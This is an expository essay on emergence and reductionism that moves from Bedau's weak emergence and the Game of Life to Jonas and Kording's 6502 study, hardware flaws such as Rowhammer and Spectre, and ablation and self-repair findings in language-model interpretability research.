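In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) proposed a definition that fits the third and fourth steps of Anderson's argument without Broad's mystery. A system has small parts, a rule for how their states change, and external conditions such as its starting state. A large-scale fact about the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rule step by step. The work then grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead the prediction goes. On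 his definition, whether a fact is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on what anyone knows, so even an archangel would have to simulate the system, though it would do so much faster.

Bedau contrasted this with strong emergence, defended by other philosophers, in which a whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts' own powers. He found it "uncomfortably like magic", and noticed that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, by then about 25 years old.

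Strong emergence is especially hard to defend in the case of digital computers. Engineers build them so that the present state and the inputs determine the next state. Someone with the circuit diagram, the contents of memory and the inputs could in principle work out every later state with pencil and paper. If a running program could affect its bits in ways the circuits could not, the machine's states would eventually differ from the calculated ones.

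A computer's behavior sometimes differs from what a simulation by hand predicts. Heat or a stray particle can flip a bit, as in the desktop failure that Elhage traced, and some programs draw random numbers from physical noise. Bedau's definition of weak emergence treats such events as additional external conditions, so a person simulating the machine with a pencil can record them and continue. Evidence for strong emergence would have to be a difference that remained after engineers had accounted for every such cause, and no such case is known.

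### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. All cells change at the same moment:

- a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live;
- a live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies.

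The glider is a pattern of five live cells, which appear below as filled circles.

| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ○●○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ |
| ○○●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●○ | ○●○○ | ○○●○ |
| ●●●○ | ○●●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●● | ○○○● |
| ○○○○ | ○●○○ | ○●●○ | ○●●○ | ○●●● |

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell in the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one under the middle of the row of three, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. By step 4 the original shape has returned, one cell further right and one further down. The rules include nothing about movement, yet the glider will keep travelling as long as nothing is in its way.

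A glider's position can be predicted without simulating every step, so it isn't weakly emergent, although popular accounts often present the glider as a model of emergence. Working through a single four-step cycle is enough to show that after four million steps the glider will have moved a million cells both horizontally and vertically. A better example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells. It throws off debris and gliders, and the only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

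People can still discover laws about such patterns by experimenting on the whole system. For example, they can run enough random starting grids to measure how often a glider soon appears. Bedau describes a richer case, a simulation in which simple agents look for food, reproduce and mutate. When researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, it drifted down to roughly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They suspected that this range balanced the need to keep good genes against the need to try new ones. To test this, they scrambled every agent's genes at step 333,333. The mutation rate rose sharply, as they expected, and later came back down.

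Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, argues that the Game of Life shows strong emergence. A model he built from the small-scale rules failed to predict some large-scale properties of the grid, while simple large-scale models predicted them easily once he had fitted them to simulation data. This is a useful warning about simplified models. But applying the rules to every cell always gives the right answer, so the first model failed because of its simplifications, and the example does not meet Broad's standard for strong emergence.

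### Questions with no general method of answer

Gliders can carry information. A glider gun is a pattern that emits a new glider at regular intervals, and an eater destroys any glider that runs into it. If a glider stands for 1 and a gap in the stream for 0, guns and eaters can act as the logic gates of a computer. Conway proved that such gates can form a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program.

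In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose someone had written a checker that could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "never stops". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

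For any program, one can build a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that settles down if and only if the program halts. A method for determining whether any given pattern will ever settle down would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. The question is undecidable even though the game's rules are simple.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pattern, but people can still settle many particular cases, such as the glider. It also concerns what will ever happen, whereas anyone can find the state at step one million by running a million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a computing system's future is unknowable in principle to someone who knows every part. It also gives no reason to prefer studying the whole over studying the parts, because a person who watches gliders and gates has no general method either.

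The theorem also assumes an unlimited grid, but real machines are finite. A machine with n bits of memory has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If it receives no further input, it must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Running it for 2<sup>n</sup> steps would therefore show whether it ever stops. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,466</sup> possible states, and no computer could run through a noticeable fraction of them.

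For real machines, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation that derivation takes, and no method can eliminate all of it. Theorists proved in the 1960s that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it stops within t steps while taking far fewer than t steps itself. This theorem, too, is about programs in general and does not show that any particular program lacks a shortcut. Bedau admits that he knows no proof that the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, and his evidence is that nobody has found another way. Some patterns do have shortcuts. Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, stores the futures of small patches and reuses them, and it can jump very regular patterns ahead by billions of steps.

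### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist on AI and reasoning, argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling something emergent does not explain it. He points out that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent is then about as informative as saying that it isn't a quark. People who call intelligence emergent feel that they have learned something, but they can't make any new predictions. He suggests deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether anything changes. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as in "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics".

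This is a fair criticism of much loose talk about emergence. When a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as examples of emergence, Yudkowsky answered that the absence of these properties was emergent too. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply, quotes that exchange and criticizes him for attacking confused users of the word while ignoring its leading proponents.

The best reply uses Bedau's definition, which does exclude some things. The glider's position is not weakly emergent, and as far as anyone knows, neither is the future of a pattern in which every cell is dead. If something is weakly emergent, looking for a formula is probably a waste of time, and the engineer should run the system instead. The term classifies a problem, much as "undecidable" does, but does not explain it. Yudkowsky's point about intelligence stands, because knowing that intelligence is weakly emergent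 would not tell anyone how it works.

In the slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical systems, suspects that weak emergence is another name for whatever current theories can't explain. Traffic jams look emergent until somebody adds the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake, and then they look like an ordinary consequence. Broad's chemistry fits this description well. The theorem about stopping within t steps does not, because a better theory will not overturn it. Rushby's doubt still shows that nobody should be confident that a particular system has no shortcut for predicting its behavior.

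Weak emergence also covers too much. Bedau accepts that a bread knife's ability to slice may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, and so may any number of arbitrary facts about a Life grid. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain proposes a second condition, that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of details can capture them. The pattern of live cells partway through the R pentomino's growth is hard to derive, but it may have no short description and so may fail this condition.

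### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from the opposite end. They ask what makes a higher level worth having, and they take software as their model. A programmer can predict what a program will do next from the values of its variables, without knowing the exact voltage on any wire. Roughly, their proposal is that a level is emergent when its own past predicts its future as well as the full details of the lower level would. In the notation of information theory, where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y, the condition is:

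I(past of the higher level; future of the higher level) = I(past of the lower level; future of the higher level)

In the Game of Life, some higher-level descriptions are enough to predict what happens next, but others leave out details that matter. "A glider in this phase at this position, on an otherwise empty grid" is enough to predict the glider's future perfectly, and a list of every cell would add nothing. The number of live cells is a much worse predictor. Four live cells in a square block stay as they are forever, while four that lie far apart all die in the next step, so predicting which will happen requires knowing where the cells are.

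This proposal answers Yudkowsky more directly than Bedau's does, because a researcher can measure how far a proposed level falls short. It also explains why we often don't need to know the parts, as with the shopkeeper who predicts the till's totals without opening it. And it describes what goes wrong when lower-level details affect a higher level, as when the flipped bit on Elhage's desktop made the source code a poor guide to what the program did.

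A level can meet the condition and still be useless. For example, the description "this computer has a case" predicts its own future about as well as anything could. The condition also applies only to levels that somebody has already thought of, so researchers still have to come up with the right concept. Rosas and colleagues demonstrate their approach on standard models from statistical physics and computational neuroscience, which are far smaller than a commercial language model.

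### "Emergent abilities" are a separate dispute

AI researchers also use "emergent" for sudden improvements in test scores as language models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy at simple arithmetic stayed near zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), then rose steeply. The paper traces its use of the word to Anderson's article.

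Emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense only loosely resembles emergence in Broad's and Bedau's. Broad and Bedau compare a system with its own parts, while Wei and colleagues compare a smaller system with a larger one. Anyone with the larger model's weights can find its arithmetic score by running it, whether or not the score was surprising. A score that rises smoothly with size might still be impossible to derive from the weights without running the model.

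Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and earns a mark only if every symbol is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
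|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement on single symbols looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores mostly became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

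This explains many of the jumps but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until their general error at predicting text fell below a threshold. A smooth curve is also of limited use to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run.

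As of 2026, the more useful disagreement is about how far ahead anyone can forecast a jump in ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Snell, Wallace and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller model size. They then used that shift to estimate where the jump would appear without the extra training. In some cases, the estimates held for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the largest model they had used.

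## Understanding a processor from its transistors

The circuits of a digital computer determine everything it does, so someone with a complete circuit diagram can calculate its behaviour but may still not understand the computer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console.

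The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?" As *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* retells the story, Lazebnik imagined a biologist who removes one transistor, finds that the radio stops working and concludes that this transistor is its most crucial component. Jonas and Kording wanted a system that was more complicated than a radio but that people still understood completely. Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists lack the data to test their algorithms, and that without tested algorithms they can't tell whether new data will be useful. He and Kording hoped to avoid this problem by studying a chip, for which engineers already know the right answer.

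### What understanding the chip would look like

An engineer explains the 6502 roughly as follows. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then either changes a number in one of its registers, which are small stores inside the chip, or exchanges data with components outside it. If the instruction is to add, an arithmetic unit adds the numbers. The unit's adder for eight-digit binary numbers is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording judged each method by whether it led towards a description like this.

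They also drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who with Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels of understanding such a system. A one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits, is small enough to describe at all three.

- The computational level concerns the problem to solve. The adder takes two digits and gives their sum as a two-digit binary number, so 0 + 0 gives 00, 0 + 1 gives 01, and 1 + 1 gives 10. The left-hand digit is the carry.
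- The algorithmic level concerns the procedure. Check whether both digits are 1. If they are, write 0 and carry 1. If not, carry 0, and write 1 if either digit is 1.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts. One design uses five NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. In the 6502's technology, a NAND gate can be two transistors in a row between the output wire and ground, plus a component that otherwise keeps the wire at a high voltage. The voltage drops, which stands for 0, only when both transistors conduct.

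The table follows the two digits, a and b, through the five gates.

| a | b | Gate 1: a, b | Gate 2: a, gate 1 | Gate 3: b, gate 1 | Sum: gates 2, 3 | Carry: gate 1 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer can change one level without changing the level above it. For example, a stored list of the four answers would solve the same problem by a different procedure, and relays could carry out the original procedure in place of transistors.

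The wiring also doesn't show which voltage stands for 1. Suppose an investigator has traced every connection but assumes that a low voltage stands for 1 and a high one for 0. Under that reading, the same ten transistors add the two digits and then add one more, giving 1 for 0 + 0, 2 for 0 + 1 and 3 for 1 + 1. To find out which reading is right, the investigator has to look at how the rest of the machine uses the result.

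### Complete data about the chip

The Visual6502 team, a group that reconstructs old processors, had already done the difficult work of mapping the chip. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. This produced a list of 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire at every moment, while neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain.

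Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each, and treated the games as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for actual play and had no working joystick, so the processor only started each game. Each simulated second produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data.

The first analysis used an algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections. In the area around three registers, it found several "types", such as transistors that store information and transistors that invert a signal. These groups were real features of the circuit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a biologist who treated the groups as the equivalent of different cell types would have been wrong.

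### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Neuroscientists often study a brain region by looking at what an animal can no longer do after damage, called a lesion, to that region. Jonas and Kording applied this method to every transistor in the processor. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
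|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Some of the 186 stopped only Donkey Kong when disabled, so the usual reasoning of lesion studies would make them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program may use.

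The one-bit adder shows how the mistake can arise. If the transistor in gate 1 that responds to b is forced on, gate 1 gives 0 whenever a is 1, regardless of b. The damaged adder still gets 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1 right, but it gives 2 for 1 + 0. A game that never computes 1 + 0 in that position while starting will start normally. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does compute it, and fails to start as a result, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong.

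The experiment therefore establishes only whether a particular game needs a particular transistor to start while all the others work. Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games. They add that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. An investigator who could choose the damaged adder's inputs would find its one wrong answer in four tries.

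The 1,565 transistors that could be lesioned without harm are not necessarily idle either. Some may belong to functions that starting a game never uses, and others may have been on anyway at the moments that mattered. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticises the practice of disturbing one element at a time. A local disturbance can have effects throughout a network, and the paper rejects the common assumption that enough single disturbances will overcome this problem. Single lesions measure only the separate effect of each transistor in an otherwise intact chip, so they do not measure interactions. Testing every pair would take about 6.2 million lesions per game.

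### Patterns without explanations

Neuroscientists also record how often a neuron fires in response to something the animal sees, and plot the result as a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses, but none of the five they present has a direct role in setting the brightness. The two are probably related because both change as the game moves from one stage to another.

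"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examined 64 transistors together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, which would lead an analyst to treat the transistors as independent. But that assumption "fails disastrously" at predicting how many of the 64 switch on at the same moment.

Transistors can have weak pairwise correlations but strong joint structure for two reasons. First, small correlations add up. If every pair of 64 transistors had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the number switching on together would be about four times (1 + 63 × 0.05) as large as for independent transistors. Second, some interactions don't appear in pairwise correlations at all. If the two inputs of an exclusive-or gate are random, its output has no correlation with either input, yet all three are never 1 together, whereas independent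 signals would all be 1 an eighth of the time. Jonas and Kording's comparison with independent transistors doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so it is not evidence that the chip depends on high-order interactions.

Other methods produced both true and false findings. Activity averaged over small areas of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but on the chip these are by-products that reveal little about how information flows. Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall. It also wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

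The best result came from reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns. Two of these followed the chip's two-phase clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of the design, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. An investigator without that list would not have had labels for the six patterns.

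### What the failure shows

Jonas and Kording conclude that current methods may not produce a meaningful understanding of the brain, "regardless of the amount of data". They concede that brains differ greatly from processors, so people should be sceptical of generalising from one to the other. They also concede that the three games used only a little of what the chip can do, and that some newer methods might have done better. Better theories would most obviously have helped, they say, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. They think neuroscientists would not manage to understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, but do not consider them incapable of it.

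This case is the clearest example of missing concepts, one of the three reasons why knowing the parts may not be enough. The information about the parts and their connections was complete, and the simulator was fast enough to be practical, at 1,000 clock cycles a second. Simulating the parts fully predicted the chip's behavior. *The MOnSter 6502*, a replica of the chip with more than 3,000 separate transistors wired as in the original on a 12-by-15-inch board, has shown the same thing in hardware by running programs in BASIC.

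If reverse engineering means producing a working copy, engineers had reverse-engineered the 6502 before Jonas and Kording began. Part of the dispute is whether that standard is high enough. Lazebnik's standard was the ability to repair a broken system. In response to both Lazebnik and the chip study, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a formal definition in which a description must preserve how a circuit computes its outputs as well as which outputs it gives.

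The study annoyed some neuroscientists. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, part of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and learning changes their wiring. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never show how the brain computes. Sejnowski's objection affects what the study implies about brains, but it doesn't change the results on the chip.

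A better reductionist objection is that engineers do understand the 6502, and they explain it through its parts, from the arithmetic unit down to the transistors. *Where are the cores in this thing?* goes further and says that the function of electronic circuits is readily predictable from their circuitry. The study therefore seems to count against methodological reductionism, the advice to look for explanations by starting at the lowest level and working upwards, but not against epistemic reductionism, the idea that the parts explain the whole.

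Engineers understand the chip because its designers wrote down how it worked, not because they studied its transistors. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij illustrate this in *Modern Alchemy* with IBM's System/360, a family of large computers that went on sale in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies had built a working clone by 1971, using licences, industrial espionage and general knowledge of how people build computers. Guest and colleagues argue that without access to the original design, there are far too many possible designs to search, and no one can get the blueprints of a brain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly holds that the 6502 study lacked "not data but a prior theory" of which structures do what.

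Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is more hopeful about working upwards from transistors. He suggests applying voltages to a single transistor to learn how it behaves, then to a handful to discover the logic gates, then to small circuits such as an adder, and finally using the wiring diagram to put the modules together. He does not test the method, but parts of it look feasible. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has only 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, possible inputs, so a simulator could try them all. The hard part is identifying which of the processor's 3,510 transistors form the adder. Benster sees the same difficulty in brains, whose modules nobody has identified with confidence.

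On chips, the difficulty is manageable for people who know what to look for. Engineers who inspect chips for hidden circuits have programs that find adders, counters and registers in an unlabelled wiring diagram by searching for structures that behave like them. This supports Jonas and Kording's remark about adders, since the structure is in the wiring and a person with the right concept can recover it. The same question arises for trained neural networks, but there nobody has a list of components to search for.

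### Whether anyone needs to know about transistors

The claim about parts and wholes also includes the idea that knowing the parts is necessary. Kamoun's (2017) reply to Lazebnik, *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, counts against this. Programmers create new apps for a phone without understanding its electronics, because they only need to know how to work with its existing software. Kamoun also imagines aliens who perfectly understand a phone's hardware but can't explain why its keyboard begins with the letters QWERTY. The explanation lies in the history of typewriters, so studying the phone's components would not reveal it.

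The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor turned the programmer's experience into a general argument in the 1960s and 1970s. Their main concern was the mind, but the argument applies directly to computers:

1. Physically different parts can perform the same function. Putnam's example was pain, which an octopus and a human may both feel although their nervous systems differ. Fodor's was money, which can be coins, paper or an entry in a ledger.
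2. A law about the function, such as a law of economics, therefore covers cases that have nothing physical in common.
3. Restated in terms of the parts, the law would become a long list of unrelated cases, and would no longer show why they all behave alike.
4. So the science of the function can't simply give way to the science of the parts.

Philosophers call the first step multiple realisability, and computers are probably the best evidence for it. The American company RCA sold a computer that accepted System/360 instructions but was advertised in its brochure as "quite different" inside. Guest and colleagues also describe a machine from the Soviet-led project with several features for handling memory and instructions that no single IBM model combined. A programmer who knew the System/360 instruction set could write for any of these machines. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the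 Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) take a similar position on the brain and oppose giving the hardware priority in explanations of the mind.

Someone can predict and explain what a program does on both the RCA and IBM computers without knowing either machine's circuits, provided they have an accurate specification of the level just below the program, such as the instruction set. A reductionist can accept this and reply that each machine still has an explanation in terms of its own parts, since each adds because of its own circuits. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that multiple realisability makes the parts insufficient for an explanation, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

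### When the lower level breaks through

A specification of the level below always omits some details, and sometimes those details matter. The MOnSter 6502 carries out the same instructions as the original chip at about a twentieth of the speed. It can't replace the chip in an Apple II, because that computer derives the timing of its video signal from the processor's clock. Under Guest and colleagues' formal definition, two computers are equivalent if they run the same programs and produce the same outputs, so the difference in speed doesn't count.

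Rowhammer, a flaw in computer memory publicly described in 2014, comes from an omission of the same kind. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed tightly in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip restores it many times a second. If a program reads one row often enough between restorations, the electrical disturbance can drain cells in a neighbouring row and flip their bits. This makes no sense at the level of software, where reading one location should never change another. In 2015 other researchers used the effect to give an ordinary program control of a whole computer.

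Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing. When a program must check something before continuing, such as whether a position lies inside a list, the processor guesses the result and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, and the program's variables keep the values they had before the guess. But the discarded steps may have copied data into the cache, a small, fast memory, which makes later reads of that data faster. An attacker who provokes a wrong guess and then times reads can work out secrets, such as passwords, that the program never revealed in its output.

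The processors vulnerable to Spectre met their specifications, which covered the values that instructions produce but not the traces they leave in the cache or the time that reads take. A programmer could have correctly proved that a program never outputs a password, and an attacker could still have recovered the password by timing reads from the cache. Rowhammer is worse, because it changes stored data that no program has overwritten, and all software relies on memory to keep that data intact. Both are cases of missing information, because a component's description leaves out one of the ways it affects its neighbours.

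Neither case shows that programmers need to understand transistors. Someone who knows about guessing and caches, which lie well above the level of transistors, can understand Spectre, and someone who knows that memory cells leak can understand Rowhammer. The level a person needs to know depends on what might go wrong, and before 2014 few programmers had any reason to think about leaking charge. Engineers have since tried to turn these discoveries into better specifications. For Spectre, they gave browser and operating system developers ways to stop the processor from guessing at sensitive points, and most other programmers can still ignore the problem. For Rowhammer, manufacturers designed memory to restore threatened rows more often, but in 2020 researchers found patterns of reading that got round this defence, so people who write sensitive software still can't rely entirely on memory to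 preserve their data.

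## Understanding a neural network from its neurons and circuits

A trained neural network is easier to inspect than the 6502. The model file lists every weight, so nobody has to photograph silicon, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model and see exactly what it does with a given input. But the network is harder to interpret, because no engineer chose its parts. A training procedure adjusted billions of weights until the outputs improved, without recording what any of them are for.

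Nobody can run every possible input through a neural network, but for a single input, people have complete information and can feasibly derive the output. They still lack a description that explains it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find one by working upwards from the parts. Nelson Elhage, who wrote that computers contain no magic, brought the same attitude to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

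### The parts and how to test them

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for each possible next token, and a higher score means a more likely token. Researchers usually name four kinds of part:

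- An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.
- A neuron computes one number from the running list and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to it. Neurons have their own layers, which alternate with the attention layers in most models.
- A feature is a pattern of activity, usually across many neurons, that people can match to a concept.
- A circuit is a group of heads, neurons or features that together produce one behaviour.

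Elhage and colleagues began with models of one or two layers and found a circuit of two attention heads. The earlier head records at each token which token came before it. The later one, which they named an induction head, uses those records to find where the current token appeared before, and copies the token that came next. A model that has read "Mrs Okafor" once can then predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Mrs". Induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. Neither head can do this alone, but describing both heads and their order explains how the circuit works, as a reductionist would hope.

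Because layers only add to the running list, the final score is roughly the sum of what each part wrote. A part's own share of the sum is its direct effect. This sounds ideal for part-by-part analysis, but what a late part writes depends on what earlier parts wrote, and this is where parts interact. To find out how much a part matters once later parts have reacted, researchers use ablation:

1. Choose a prompt with a clear right answer and a number to measure. For "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the number can be the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".
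2. Run the model normally and record what every part writes.
3. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace one part's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated prompt.
4. Let the later layers run on the altered list, and compare the new number with the old one.

Activation patching is the same procedure, except that the researcher takes the replacement from the model's run on a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer. If replacing one head's output moves the answer from "Mary" towards "John", that head carries information about which name to give.

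In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that the effect patching assigns to a part combines the part's own effect with interaction effects, which depend on the state of other parts. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, these interaction effects hid some parts and made others look more important than they were.

### Two parts that back each other up

Suppose the margin between the right and wrong answers is 10. Head A adds 8 and the rest of the model adds 2. Head B adds nothing while A works, but adds 7 if A's contribution is missing.

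| Heads working | Margin |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 9 |
| Neither | 2 |

Removing A lowers the score by 1 point and removing B does not change it, but removing both lowers it by 8. Someone who tests one head at a time will conclude that A barely matters and B does not matter at all, and will expect removing both to lower the score by only 1. By the formula for interaction effects, the interaction is 10 − 10 − 9 + 2 = −7. Starting with neither head and testing the effect of adding each one alone misleads in the other direction, because A adds 8 points and B adds 7, but together they add only 8.

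A different arrangement can look the same in a single ablation. Suppose head P writes 10 and a later neuron N responds by writing −7, which leaves 3. Removing P also stops N's response, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 10. Again 7 points seem to have come back, but this is because N no longer subtracts them, not because another part has taken over P's role. Removing both parts distinguishes the two cases. Taking out both A and B does far more damage than taking out A alone, while taking out both P and N does no more than taking out P alone.

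### Self-repair in language models

Both patterns occur in real models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They expected each ablation to weaken the model's answer by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers would also lose an input they relied on. For most prompts and layers, it weakened the answer by less.

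When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and late neuron layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less. In the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the loss explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, but at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from the late neuron layers suppressing the leading answer less.

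An earlier team had suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a model at random, might cause the model to develop backup parts. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, in several families of models and on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers in the running list to a standard overall size. If a head contributes 0.5 of a score of 15, removing it should leave 14.5. But the numbers in the list are now slightly smaller overall, so LayerNorm might magnify what remains by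 2%, which brings the score back to 14.79 and recovers more than half of the loss, although no other part has changed what it adds to the list.

The prompt about Mary and John comes from the best-documented case. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, three of the 144 attention heads help to copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, or from odds of about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Eight heads that earlier researchers had labelled backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

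Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in every one-at-a-time measurement of the intact model. They instead measure the damage from removing each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the damage grows. This growth is the sum of the interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed heads, so the combinations don't have to be tested separately. The ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

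But a researcher has to know which main heads to remove before using the method. It also did less well in 12 other tests on several kinds of circuit, where the ranking agreed with measured repair 11 times but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

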